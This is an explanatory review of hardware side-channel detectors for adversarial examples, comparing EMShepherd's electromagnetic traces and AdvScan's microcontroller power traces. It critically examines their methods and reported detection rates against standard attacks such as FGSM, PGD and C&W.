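# Detecting adversarial inputs to neural networks from hardware side channels

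## Background: adversarial inputs, hardware signals and detectors

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. The usual target is an image classifier. For example, an attacker shifts the pixel values in a picture of a sandal by amounts that a person would not notice, and a neural network that had labelled the picture correctly now labels it as trousers. Since Szegedy and colleagues first described the effect in image classifiers, researchers have proposed many defences. Most work in software, by retraining the network, filtering its inputs or inspecting its internal values.

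A smaller line of work uses measurements of the hardware. When a chip runs a neural network, its current draw, electromagnetic emissions and running time depend partly on the data it processes. Security engineers call such a measurable by-product of computation a side channel, and the series of measurements from one run of the network (one inference) a trace. Side channels are best known for their use in attacks, especially to recover cryptographic keys, but here the device's owner uses them to flag inputs that an attacker has altered. *EMShepherd* (Ding, Gongye and colleagues, 2023) does this with electromagnetic emissions from an accelerator, a circuit built to run neural networks. *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) uses the power draw of a microcontroller.

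### Adversarial examples and four ways to make them

Let C(x) be the class that a network assigns to an input x, and C\*(x) the correct class. An attacker adds a perturbation δ to x to get x′ = x + δ, which must stay close to x and be a valid input. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, for example, those of x′ must stay in that range. An untargeted attack succeeds if C(x′) ≠ C\*(x), while a targeted attack succeeds only if C(x′) = t, where t is a wrong class the attacker picked beforehand.

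"Close" needs a measure of distance. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three in common use:

- L0 is the number of pixels that differ at all.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean distance, √(Σδᵢ²).
- L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, max|δᵢ|.

If an attacker brightens every pixel of a 28 × 28 grey-scale image by 0.01, the L0 distance from the original is 784, the L2 distance is 0.28 and the L∞ distance is 0.01. If the attacker turns one black pixel white, all three distances equal 1. An attack can therefore be small under one measure and large under another, so a claim about robustness means little without the measure and the maximum distance allowed. Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly.

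*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such small changes matter using only linear algebra. A neuron first takes a weighted sum of its inputs, wᵀx, and the perturbation δ adds wᵀδ to that sum. If no pixel may move by more than ε, the attacker gets the largest increase by moving every pixel by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the sum grows by εmn. For ε = 0.01 and m = 0.5, that is about 4 with 784 inputs and about 750 with the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image. This explanation is useful for hardware detection because it describes the attack as pushing the network's activations, the values its neurons output, away from their values for the clean image.

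The same paper turned the argument into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The loss L measures how badly the network does on the true label y, and its gradient shows for each pixel whether a higher value would make the loss rise or fall. FGSM moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

This takes one step and very little computation. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images.

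Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind. After each step, it moves the image to the nearest point in the permitted region, so the total change never exceeds the limit. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran PGD from up to 100,000 random starting points around a single image and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They also used PGD for adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels.

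*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes an untargeted attack that looks for the smallest L2 change that alters an image's label, whereas FGSM and PGD work within a fixed limit. The algorithm treats the network as if it were linear near the current image, so that flat boundaries separate the classes. It computes the nearest boundary, steps onto it, and repeats from the new point until the label changes, with a final overshoot of 2% to land on the far side. In the paper's tests, the average perturbation was about a fifth the size of FGSM's, and about a tenth on ImageNet photographs.

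Carlini and Wagner's own attack (C&W) treats the search as one optimisation problem:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Z stands for the logits, the class scores before the network converts them to probabilities. The second term falls until the target class t leads every other class by the margin κ, and then stays constant. The attacker finds a suitable constant c by a form of binary search. With κ = 0, examples barely cross the decision boundary, as DeepFool's do. A larger κ makes the network more confident in the wrong class but requires a larger change to the input. These cases could differ in how hard they are to detect, since an example deep inside the target class may also resemble that class more closely in the network's internal activity.

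### Why power, emissions and timing depend on the data

A digital circuit stores a bit as the presence or absence of charge, and it spends energy whenever a bit changes. Engineers write the resulting dynamic power as

P = aCV²f

where C is the capacitance of the circuit's wires and gates, V the supply voltage, f the clock frequency and a the activity factor, the fraction of the capacitance that the circuit charges in an average clock cycle. The design fixes C, and power management sets V and f. The activity factor depends on the data.

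Suppose a register has eight wires, each with a capacitance of 10 femtofarads, and runs at 1 volt. Each bit flip, in either direction, dissipates ½CV² as heat, which is 5 femtojoules. Changing the stored number from 127 (01111111) to 128 (10000000) flips all eight bits and dissipates 40 femtojoules. Changing it from 128 to 129 (10000001) flips only one bit and dissipates 5 femtojoules, even though the number again changes by one. With a 100 MHz clock, the register would use 4 microwatts if all eight bits flipped every cycle and half a microwatt if only one did.

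The Hamming distance between two successive values is the number of bits that differ between them, and the Hamming weight of a single value is the number of ones in it. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (Méndez Real and Salvador, 2021) describes both as common models of what a circuit leaks. A neural network's weights stay the same from one inference to the next. If the program and operating conditions also stay the same, a difference between two traces comes from the input, the activations it produces, and noise.

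To record a trace, the defender can put a small resistor in the supply line and measure the voltage across it. According to Paul and Zuzak, the fluctuations are visible because the wires that distribute power cannot fully compensate for sudden demands for current, so the supply voltage dips. Changing currents also create an electromagnetic field, which a probe can pick up without touching the circuit.

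The effect can be large even on big processors. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) multiplied matrices of the same size with the same algorithm on an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor (GPU), and found that power varied by up to 67% depending on the values in the matrices. That figure compares two extremes, matrices with fixed values and matrices with random ones, according to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), which reviews this evidence. Two natural images passing through the same trained network are likely to differ far less, and an image and its adversarial copy are even more similar to begin with.

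Timing is a less dependable signal. The same review reports that Gregersen and colleagues (2024) found power changes of nearly 40% on an A100 while the average run time stayed constant to the microsecond. They had chosen a matrix size that avoided consistent throttling, in which a chip lowers its clock frequency to stay within its power or temperature limit. Throttling can turn a difference in power into a difference in run time. *DGEMM performance is data-dependent* (2019) describes this on ordinary processors, where the cores ran at higher frequencies and finished sooner when the matrix elements shared more of their trailing bits. The paper's best explanation is the energy used by bit flips. Some of the processors tested did not show the effect.

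The direction of the effect also doesn't always match what a simple model would suggest. In a *Hot Pixels* (2023) experiment, the GPU of an Apple M1 repeated one logical operation on numbers with 0 to 32 bits set. As the number of set bits rose, both the steady clock frequency (correlation −0.961) and the power (−0.963) fell. A defender can hardly predict this from the formula, which is a good reason to learn what normal traces look like by measuring the actual device.

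Skipping work is a more direct cause of timing differences. Many networks use the ReLU function, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A large share of the activations is then zero, and some hardware and software skips multiplications by zero because they don't change the sum. The running time therefore depends on how many neurons the image activates. For example, if a neuron has 1,000 inputs and the circuit does one multiplication per cycle, an image that leaves 600 inputs at zero takes 400 cycles, and one that leaves 450 at zero takes 550. A design that performs every multiplication takes the same time for both images, although its power draw may still differ.

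### The class-mismatch hypothesis

Most of the detectors look for a hardware trace that differs from those of benign inputs with the same label. Images of the same class tend to activate a network in similar ways. An adversarial example gets the label of one class but started as a member of another and still looks like that other class, so it should activate the network differently from benign inputs with the same label. If the trace reflects this activity, it should differ too.

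A detector can therefore be built from benign inputs alone. The defender runs them through the device, records the traces, and builds a profile for each class. When the network assigns a new input the label ŷ, the detector measures how far the input's trace lies from the profile of class ŷ and flags the input if the distance exceeds a threshold for that class. This can work even when the perturbation is too small to see in the trace, because the detector compares the trace with those of typical members of the wrongly predicted class, not with the trace of the clean image.

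Ding and colleagues illustrate the idea with class activation maps, which show the parts of an image that drive a network's prediction. Their example is a single image of a sandal that a C&W attack caused the network to classify as "trouser". The image's maps did not resemble those of real trousers, and they differed more from those of real sandals with each successive layer.

Paul and Zuzak tested the link to power more directly. On a small digit classifier, they generated 100 adversarial examples with each of FGSM, PGD and C&W, all meant to make the classifier read a 0 as a 6, and recorded the last layer's activations and power trace. The activation score was the distance from the average activations of benign zeros. The power score was one minus the similarity between the trace and a benign template, using the template for 0 for benign zeros and the template for 6 for adversarial examples.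 Both scores clearly separated the two groups. The power result supports the hypothesis. The activation result supports it less than it seems to, because a genuine 6 would also lie far from the average zero. Showing that the adversarial examples are unusual for the class they end up in would require measuring their distance from benign sixes.

It is also unclear where in the network the mismatch should be greatest. Ding and colleagues say that depth amplifies the effect of a perturbation, and Paul and Zuzak found the strongest signal in the last layer, though their layer-by-layer test used only one adversarial input. It is equally plausible that the mismatch shrinks with depth, because by the last layer the network has settled on the wrong class, and its activity should look more typical of that class than it did in earlier layers.

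Detection is also harder because networks misclassify some benign inputs. The classifier in Ding and colleagues' main experiment labels 91.2% of a set of clothing images correctly, so it mislabels about nine benign images in a hundred. A coat misclassified as a shirt may well produce a trace unlike that of a typical shirt. The detector cannot tell this from an attack, and if it flags the image, that counts as a false alarm.

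### Who attacks and who defends

The attacker usually controls only the input and has no physical access to the hardware. The attacker may know the whole network, including its weights, or may query the device to train a substitute network and attack the substitute. The defender owns the device and can attach a probe or a resistor to it, but often knows very little about the network.

Paul and Zuzak give a commercial reason why a defender might be able to measure the hardware but not inspect the network. A carmaker's supplier might buy a camera module whose vision software comes as a compiled program under a restrictive licence. The supplier can measure the module's power line but cannot read the weights. In their threat model, the vendor may even be the attacker or help one. Ding and colleagues make similar assumptions and exclude networks that run in the cloud, where the user has no physical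 access to the hardware.

A detector for this setting is black-box, meaning it has access to the predicted label and an outside signal but not to weights or activations. It also needs benign inputs of each class to build its profiles. These are easy to get from a public dataset but may be harder to get in areas such as medical imaging.

### What a trace can add

There is a limit to what any such detector can know. Let M record whether someone tampered with the input, X be the input that the network receives, and T the trace. With the network fixed, the trace is a noisy function of the computation, and the computation is a function of the input. The three therefore form a chain, M → X → T. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, then gives

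I(M; T) ≤ I(M; X)

where I, the mutual information, is the amount by which knowledge of one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. The proof is short. The information that X and T jointly hold about M can be split up in two ways:

I(M; X) + I(M; T | X) = I(M; T) + I(M; X | T)

Once X is known, the remaining variation in T is noise unrelated to tampering, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so the inequality follows. It still holds if the predicted label is added to the trace, because the label is also a function of the input.

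So the trace holds no more information about tampering than the input does. A software detector with the input, the weights and enough computing power could do at least as well as one that reads the trace, because it could compute every activation exactly. This assumes that only the input was tampered with. If someone altered the weights or the chip, the trace could contain evidence that the input lacks.

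Whether an image is adversarial depends on the network it is meant to fool, and a defender without the weights cannot inspect how that network responds internally. I think the best reason to use a hardware trace is that it gives this defender a rough record of the response without the model owner's help.

Using side channels may also reduce the overhead of detection. Paul and Zuzak point out that software methods that transform the input often need extra passes through the network or an auxiliary model, while a trace comes from an inference that the device performs anyway. Measuring and analysing the trace still adds some overhead, and the measuring equipment ranges from a resistor and a converter already on the chip to a laboratory oscilloscope.

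Ding and colleagues describe their detector as air-gapped, meaning that it is separate from the system it monitors, so malicious software on that system could not simply switch it off. This isolation helps against a stronger attacker than the usual one, who controls only the input and has no software on the system. The isolation is also incomplete, because the detector still gets the predicted label from the monitored system.

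### How to score a detector

Suppose that a detector flags TP adversarial examples (true positives) and misses FN (false negatives), and that it flags FP benign inputs (false positives) and lets TN through (true negatives). The experiments report some or all of these measures:

- Detection rate, also called recall: TP / (TP + FN), the share of adversarial examples that the detector flags.
- False-positive rate: FP / (FP + TN), the share of benign inputs that it flags.
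- Precision: TP / (TP + FP), the share of flags that are correct.
- F1 score: TP / (TP + ½(FP + FN)), which combines precision and detection rate in one number and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

A detection rate means little on its own, because a detector that flags every input detects 100% of adversarial ones. Ding and colleagues therefore compare detectors by detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate of 10%.

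Precision and F1 also depend on the share of adversarial inputs in the test set. On 5,000 adversarial and 5,000 benign inputs, a detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10% raises 4,500 correct flags and 500 false ones, for a precision of 90% and an F1 score of 0.90. On 100 adversarial and 9,900 benign inputs, the same detector raises 90 correct flags and 990 false ones, and its precision drops to about 8% and its F1 score to 0.15.

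Ding and colleagues choose F1 because adversarial inputs are rare in practice. But they define the three quantities in its formula as rates instead of counts, so the result is always the score for a test set that is half adversarial, no matter how rare attacks are. In this example, that score is 0.90.

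## EMShepherd: electromagnetic traces from an FPGA accelerator

Ding and colleagues designed EMShepherd for cases such as a medical model whose supplier keeps its internals confidential. An attacker could alter a CT scan of a patient with Covid so that the model reports a negative result, and the user would have no other evidence. EMShepherd adds the electromagnetic trace of the inference as a second source of evidence, without ever receiving the scan itself.

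### From the probe to a spectrogram

The experiments use Xilinx's Deep Learning Processing Unit (DPU), an accelerator design for a field-programmable gate array (FPGA). An FPGA is a chip whose circuits the owner can reconfigure after manufacture. The DPU runs at 150 MHz on a small Ultra96-V2 board and does up to 1,600 multiplications and additions per clock cycle. For each image, a workstation sends the board a command to run the network, and an oscilloscope records the signal from an electromagnetic probe.

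Most of the tests use LeNet-5, a small network with two convolutional layers followed by three dense layers. Convolutional layers slide filters across the image, and each neuron in a dense layer receives every output of the previous layer. After a filter removes frequencies far from 150 MHz, the trace shows separate bursts of activity, which the detector uses to cut it into segments. The image affects the height of the bursts but not their number, which depends on the network and the accelerator. One layer can produce several bursts because the chip has limited memory and may have to move data on or off the chip partway through. The first six segments each have more than 30,000 samples, and the later ones have fewer than 10,000. Ding and colleagues infer that the long segments come from the convolutional layers.

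The next step is a short-time Fourier transform, which shows how the strength of each frequency changes over time. If Bₘ is segment m and w is half the window length, the transform is

Sₘ(t, f) = ∫ Bₘ(τ) e^(−j2πfτ) dτ, with τ running from (t − 1)w to (t + 1)w

The window is 256 points long, fades out at both ends, and moves forward by half its length at each step. The detector keeps only 15 frequency bands around the operating frequency. This turns a segment of 30,000 points into a spectrogram, a two-dimensional image with about 234 time steps and 15 values per step, or roughly 3,500 numbers.

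To check that this step preserves the useful signal, Ding and colleagues recorded traces for two classes of clothing and computed t-statistics, which measure the difference between two averages relative to the noise. The largest value was 173 for the spectrogram, 163 for the raw trace and 152 for a single spectrum of the whole trace. The spectrogram's 6% lead over the raw trace is weak evidence that spectrograms carry more information, because it comes from one point and one pair of classes. Better reasons to use spectrograms are their smaller size and their shape, which suits standard image classifiers.

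### One classifier per segment, one autoencoder per class

For each segment, the defender trains a separate VGG-11 network, a standard image classifier, to predict the input image's class from the spectrogram alone. Ding and colleagues tested this on the first 18 segments of LeNet-5's trace, using Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale clothing images in ten classes. The classifiers reached 23% to 70% accuracy on 12 segments and 10% on the other six, which is no better than guessing. They did best overall on the six long segments, with 56% to 70% accuracy.

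The final detector uses only the signals from the convolutional layers. The dense layers finish quickly and use less of the chip in parallel, so they leave a weaker trace. On this accelerator, a mismatch that appeared only in the last layers would be hard to detect, even if it were clear in the activations.

The individual classifiers don't have to be accurate, because the detector looks for unusual patterns in their outputs. In one example, the classifier for the first segment scores a picture of a sneaker 0.88 for "sneaker", while the classifier for a later segment scores it 0.49 for "sneaker" and 0.48 for "sandal". If real sneakers usually produce this near-tie, an input labelled "sneaker" is suspicious when it scores very high for a single class in the later segment.

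The detector joins the logits from all the segment classifiers into one vector. With six segments and ten classes, for example, the vector has 60 entries. It then passes the vector to a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and tries to rebuild the input from them. There is one autoencoder for each class, and it learns from the benign inputs to which the monitored network gave that label. It should therefore rebuild typical vectors for the class well and unusual ones badly. The detector flags an input with predicted label ŷ if

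ℓ_recon + λ · ℓ_KL > L_ŷ

Here ℓ_recon is the reconstruction error, ℓ_KL measures how far the compressed version is from a Gaussian distribution, and λ sets the balance between the two. L_ŷ is the threshold for the class, chosen on benign inputs. Ding and colleagues tried compressed versions of two to nine numbers and found that the size made little difference, though six was slightly better than the rest.

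They also plotted the joined logits of one adversarial example beside those of two benign images. The adversarial example differed from both but was closer to the image from its original class than to the one from its target class. This matches the class-mismatch hypothesis, although a single example can only illustrate it.

### Detection on Fashion-MNIST

The main test covers five attacks on LeNet-5. Three are versions of PGD that limit the L1 distance (the sum of all the pixel changes), the L2 distance or the L∞ distance. The other two are C&W and DeepFool, both with L2. Each target class has 9,000 adversarial examples, 1,000 from each of the other nine classes.

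Ding and colleagues report detection rates at a 10% false-positive rate for two of the attacks, PGD with L2 and C&W, and give an average of 94%. The results by class in their table average 93.8% for C&W, which matches that figure, but only 91.0% for PGD.

Detection rates differ sharply between target classes, which the mean doesn't show. Of the 20 combinations of attack and target class, 15 have a detection rate of at least 99.5%, and the other five have rates between 65% and 75%. The detector catches 74.9% of PGD examples and 72.4% of C&W examples when the target is "T-shirt", and 68.0% and 65.6% when it is "shirt". For "coat", it catches 67.4% of PGD examples but all of the C&W examples.

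According to the paper's abstract, EMShepherd has "a 100% detection rate on most types of adversarial samples". This is true if each combination of attack and target class counts as a type, since 13 of the 20 reach exactly 100%, but not if a type means an attack method, since neither method reaches 100% across all classes. The rates for individual classes also matter more than the mean to an attacker who can choose the target, because about a third of the examples aimed at the label "shirt" get past the detector.

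The paper gives F1 scores for all five attacks. Trousers, sandals, sneakers and ankle boots score 0.999 under every attack. Shirts score lowest, at about 0.76 under L2 PGD, C&W and DeepFool. That is worse than it looks, because Ding and colleagues compute F1 from rates, so a detector that flags every input would score 1 / (1 + ½), or 0.67.

Of the PGD attacks, L1 was the easiest to detect and L2 the hardest. Ding and colleagues suggest that an L1 attack changes only a few pixels, so the trace still resembles that of the original class. An L∞ attack scatters changes across the image, and the trace resembles neither class. An L2 attack concentrates its changes around the object, which may put the trace somewhere between the two classes. They did not test this explanation separately.

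### Why similar clothes are hard to separate

LeNet-5 itself has trouble with these classes. It often mistakes shirts for T-shirts, pullovers or coats. Its F1 scores are 0.84 for T-shirts, 0.83 for coats and 0.70 for shirts, compared with more than 0.9 for the other classes. The segment classifiers have the same difficulty. In the first three segments, their F1 scores were 0.37, 0.04 and 0.08 for shirts, compared with 0.81, 0.86 and 0.92 for trousers.

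This weakens the detector in two ways. First, coats and shirts have similar shapes and activate the network similarly, so a coat that an attacker has disguised as a shirt produces a trace close to that of a real shirt. Second, the autoencoder for "shirt" is trained on every benign image that LeNet-5 labels as a shirt, including mislabeled coats and pullovers. It therefore learns to reconstruct the traces of some coats, and a coat that gets the label through an attack will not stand out from them.

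The measured detection rates for shirts, 68.0% and 65.6%, fit this account. If the detector caught every adversarial example from the six classes that LeNet-5 rarely confuses with shirts and missed every one that started as a T-shirt, pullover or coat, its detection rate would be six ninths, or 67%. Ding and colleagues don't break the results down by original class, so the match could be a coincidence. Resemblance also doesn't explain why the detector missed a third of the PGD examples aimed at "coat" but none of the C&W ones.

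If the account is right, the weakness would also affect any task in which similar-looking classes require different actions, such as distinguishing two speed-limit signs that differ in one digit.

### A larger network on CIFAR-10

Ding and colleagues also tested a network with five convolutional and two dense layers, modelled on the VGG family. It correctly classifies 90.5% of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. In this network, each convolutional layer produced one segment, whose length was proportional to the number of multiplications in the layer. The segment classifiers reached 42%, 46%, 43% and 49% accuracy for the first four layers and 27% for the fifth, where many filters run at the same time and their signals overlap.

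With the best threshold, the detector caught close to 100% of the adversarial examples "with some false positives". Its F1 scores range from 0.906 for deer to 0.821 for horses. If the detection rate is 100% and F1 is calculated from rates, as before, these scores correspond to false-positive rates of about 21% for deer and 44% for horses.

The test also used only PGD with L1, the version that was easiest to detect on Fashion-MNIST. It shows that a trace from a larger network still carries information about the class, but it is weak evidence that the detector works well on larger networks.

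### Sampling rate and delay

A lower sampling rate is one likely reason for the weaker results on CIFAR-10. The larger network takes longer to run, so its traces take up more storage, and the paper's example trace was sampled at only 1 GHz (1 billion samples per second). In a separate test on the first segment of LeNet-5's trace, the classifier's accuracy was 32% at both 0.5 and 1 GHz and 65% at 2 GHz. It rose only slightly at higher rates, to 67% at 4 and 10 GHz and 68% at 20 GHz.

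In theory, a sampling rate just above 300 MHz is enough to capture a 150 MHz signal, yet accuracy doubled when the rate rose from 1 to 2 GHz. Some of the useful signal may lie at higher frequencies. The transform could also explain the improvement, because a window fixed at 256 points would cover 256 nanoseconds at 1 GHz but only 128 at 2 GHz.

Accuracy varied with the length of the window. It was 0.56 with 128 points, 0.67 with 256 and 0.34 with 1,024. The paper's text gives 128 as the best length, but its table shows 256. The number of frequency bands changed along with the window length, so the test does not isolate the effect of length. A defender would probably have to repeat this tuning for a chip with a different clock speed.

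Ding and colleagues say that on-chip power sensors could replace the oscilloscope if their resolution were high enough. That condition would be hard to meet if the sensors needed to take about 2 billion samples per second.

The detector produces its result 169 milliseconds after the network finishes. Processing the trace takes 10 milliseconds, the segment classifiers take 128 and the autoencoder takes 31. The classifiers take the longest because the detector runs several 11-layer networks to monitor a five-layer one. Handling one image at a time, it could check about six images per second. Ding and colleagues propose running the classifiers in parallel and starting on each segment while the DPU is still computing the next. The detector doesn't slow the monitored network, but to prevent harm rather than just report it afterwards, the device must hold back the network's output until the detector's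 result is ready.

The number and length of the segments depend on the network and the accelerator, so each new combination requires new traces and newly trained classifiers. The paper describes EMShepherd as a portable "plug and play" device, but all the experiments used the DPU.

### Comparison with software detectors

Ding and colleagues compared EMShepherd with four software detectors on the same two attacks, again at a 10% false-positive rate. Two of the detectors, kernel density estimation (KDE) and Network Invariant Checking (NIC), need the network's internal values. KDE measures how close an input's activations are to those of benign inputs, and NIC learns which neurons are normally active for each class and what values they take.

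The other two work from the image. Feature squeezing simplifies the image, for example by reducing the number of grey levels, and flags the original if the network's prediction changes too much. MagNet trains autoencoders on benign images and flags any image that they reconstruct poorly.

These are the mean detection rates over the ten target classes, computed from the paper's results, with each detector's lowest rate for any class and attack:

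| Detector | Input to the detector | PGD (L2) | C&W (L2) | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMShepherd | trace, label | 91.0% | 93.8% | 65.6% |
| KDE | activations | 53.9% | 57.6% | 42.4% |
| NIC | activations | 54.2% | 81.8% | 41.4% |
| Feature squeezing | image, prediction | 58.0% | 68.5% | 39.6% |
| MagNet | image | 86.0% | 67.8% | 62.3% |

EMShepherd has the highest mean detection rate for both attacks, and its lowest rate is slightly higher than MagNet's. But at least one software detector did better in each of EMShepherd's five weak cases. MagNet detected 88.0% of the PGD examples aimed at "T-shirt", 82.0% for "coat" and 87.4% for "shirt". NIC detected 82.0% of the C&W examples aimed at "T-shirt" and 74.0% for "shirt".

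EMShepherd's lead must come from how the detectors use their information, or from how well the experimenters adapted the rival detectors to this network and dataset, because the data-processing inequality means the trace can't provide more information than the image and the network's weights. The result for NIC is especially striking because NIC works with exact activations, while the trace is a noisy record of them. NIC caught 54.2% of PGD examples, compared with 91.0% for EMShepherd.

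A useful control would feed the true activations into the same chain of classifiers and autoencoders. An even easier one would train a second, ordinary image classifier and flag every image on which the two networks disagree. The segment classifiers do something similar with a noisier input. Without such controls, the comparison can't separate the trace's contribution from that of the detector's design.

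Two of the detectors compared with EMShepherd have much higher detection rates in their own papers. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) reports an overall detection rate of 98.15% on MNIST at a false-positive rate of 3.98%, and 84.53% on CIFAR-10 at 4.93%. Its detector caught every C&W example with L2 on both datasets. In the comparison with EMShepherd it caught 68.5%, even though the higher false-positive rate of 10% should have made detection easier.

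Different datasets may explain part of this gap, since neither of these is Fashion-MNIST. The MNIST network that Xu and colleagues used was 99.43% accurate and made its predictions with very high confidence. LeNet-5 is less accurate on Fashion-MNIST. If its predictions for benign images also shift more when the images are simplified, the detector needs a higher threshold and misses more attacks.

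Feature squeezing's performance also depends on its settings. Reducing images to pure black and white detected 90.3% of adversarial examples on MNIST but only 1.3% on CIFAR-10. Ding and colleagues don't say which settings they used for any of the four competing detectors, so a reader cannot tell whether they tested feature squeezing fairly. Its low score on PGD is less surprising, because in the original feature squeezing paper it detected only 55% of CIFAR-10 examples from the basic iterative method, which is closely related to PGD.

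MagNet's figures are harder to compare because they combine detection with correction. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) reports 99.5% on MNIST and 93.7% on CIFAR-10 against the C&W L2 attack, with thresholds that allowed each detector a false-positive rate between 0.1% and 1%. An adversarial example counts as a success if MagNet either flags it or corrects it so that the network classifies it properly.

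In tests by Xu and colleagues on their own set of attacks, MagNet's detectors caught 95.61% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST and 50.46% on CIFAR-10. The 86.0% and 67.8% in the EMShepherd comparison fall between those rates, so they are plausible for a new dataset, but they do not establish that EMShepherd would beat a carefully tuned MagNet.

### The claim about adaptive attacks

The attacks in these experiments try to fool the network but not the detector. Ding and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack, but they argue that one would be "extremely hard" because the electromagnetic signal depends on the computation in complex ways that an attacker cannot easily write down.

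MagNet's history is a reason to doubt such claims. According to *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017), attackers who trained their own copy of MagNet and built adversarial examples against it got past the original more than 99% of the time. An attacker with the same type of board could try something similar against EMShepherd. An attacker who knows the weights may not need to model the signal. They can look for a perturbation that makes the convolutional activations resemble those of the target class, and the trace should change with the activations.

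## AdvScan: power traces from a microcontroller

EMShepherd needs a fast oscilloscope and a separate neural network for each segment of the trace. AdvScan reduces each trace to a single number and compares it with a stored average. Paul and Zuzak designed it for much smaller devices called microcontrollers, which are cheap chips that combine a processor with a small memory. Engineers call the models that run on these chips TinyML.

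### From the resistor to a similarity score

The defender puts a 10-ohm resistor in the supply line and records the voltage across it, which rises by 10 millivolts for each extra milliamp the chip draws. AdvScan uses only traces from the model's last layer, a dense layer, because that layer gave the clearest signal in the layer-by-layer test. An external converter takes 105 million samples per second, so a trace of 5,000 samples lasts about 48 microseconds.

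Single traces are noisy. Paul and Zuzak compared a benign CIFAR-10 image with a PGD image that the model assigned to the same class, and the raw traces looked almost the same. Averaging 150 traces from each group made the difference visible, but a defender can't rely on averaging, because an attacker may submit an image only once.

AdvScan instead filters the trace, keeping only frequencies within 10 kHz of 26.25 MHz, where the spectrum of every benign trace had a peak. Paul and Zuzak attribute this peak to the chip's own activity, because random noise would not produce the same peak each time. After filtering, even single benign and adversarial traces differed visibly, although their correlations with a reference trace showed only "a small gap".

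Before deployment, the defender builds a profile for each class:

1. Run the model on benign inputs from the class, and record and filter a trace for each. The paper's worked example uses 101 traces.
2. Pick one of the traces at random as the template.
3. Compute the Pearson correlation between the template and each of the other 100 traces.
4. Store the template, along with the mean and standard deviation of the correlations.

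The Pearson correlation of two traces a and b is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(bᵢ − b̄)² )

where ā and b̄ are their averages. It equals 1 if the traces have the same shape, even if one is larger than the other, and it is close to 0 if they are unrelated.

For each new input, the detector records one trace, filters it and correlates it with the template for the predicted class. It then uses a t-test to compare this correlation with the profile's mean. The resulting p-value is the probability of a distance from the mean at least this large if the input is benign. The detector flags the input if the p-value is below 10⁻⁵, a threshold the owner can change.

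### 40 misses in 318,400 inputs

Paul and Zuzak tested three models on two microcontrollers, the STM32F303RC and the STM32L562RE. They generated adversarial inputs with FGSM, PGD and the L0, L2 and L∞ versions of C&W. For FGSM and PGD, the maximum change to each input value ranged from 0.01 to 0.1 across runs.

| Dataset | Model | Inputs per device | Misses, STM32F303RC | Misses, STM32L562RE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
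| MNIST | two convolutional layers, one dense | 46,000 | 4 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 46,000 | 7 | 3 |
| Speech Commands (spoken words) | DS-CNN | 67,200 | 15 | 9 |

In total, AdvScan missed 40 adversarial examples in 318,400 inputs and flagged no benign ones. The paper doesn't say how many of the inputs were benign, but the totals suggest a hundred per class. Ten classes give 90 pairs of an original class and a different target class. A hundred examples for each pair and each of the five attacks make 45,000 adversarial examples, and 1,000 benign inputs bring the total to 46,000.

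*MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (Banbury, Reddi and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of Speech Commands with 12 classes. The same calculation gives 66,000 adversarial and 1,200 benign inputs, a total of 67,200. Since both totals match exactly, the test probably had 312,000 adversarial inputs and only 6,400 benign ones.

These numbers give a detection rate of 99.987%. The paper's abstract gives 99.984%, which matches the overall accuracy on the STM32F303RC alone. The difference is trivial, but the test used too few benign inputs to confirm the false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 that the threshold implies. With 6,400 benign inputs, a detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.047% would still have a 5% chance of producing no false alarms.

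AdvScan's lack of false alarms on misclassified benign inputs is also surprising. Banbury and colleagues report 86.5% accuracy for their CIFAR-10 model and 91.6% for their speech model. If Paul and Zuzak's models were about as accurate, they misclassified roughly 135 of the 1,000 benign photographs and 100 of the 1,200 benign recordings on each device. AdvScan should have flagged many of these if the class-mismatch hypothesis is right.

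The benign test set may have contained only correctly classified inputs, though the paper doesn't mention excluding misclassified ones. That would make the reported false-positive rate lower than the rate in use. If the set did include misclassified inputs, the detector must be responding to something other than class mismatch.

### The printed test would flag most benign inputs

The paper gives the test statistic as

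t = (x̄ − μ₀) / (s / √n)

where x̄ is the mean of a sample, s its standard deviation, n its size and μ₀ a hypothetical population mean. This is the usual one-sample t-test, which asks whether a population's average could be μ₀. AdvScan needs to know whether one new value could have come from the population, which is a different question. The following arithmetic is an independent check and does not come from the paper.

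With n = 100, a two-sided p-value below 10⁻⁵ requires |t| > 4.66. The standard error s/√n is a tenth of the standard deviation s, so the test flags any input whose correlation is more than 0.47 standard deviations from the profile's mean. If benign correlations follow the fitted normal distribution, the detector would flag about 64% of benign inputs, or around 4,100 of 6,400, rather than zero.

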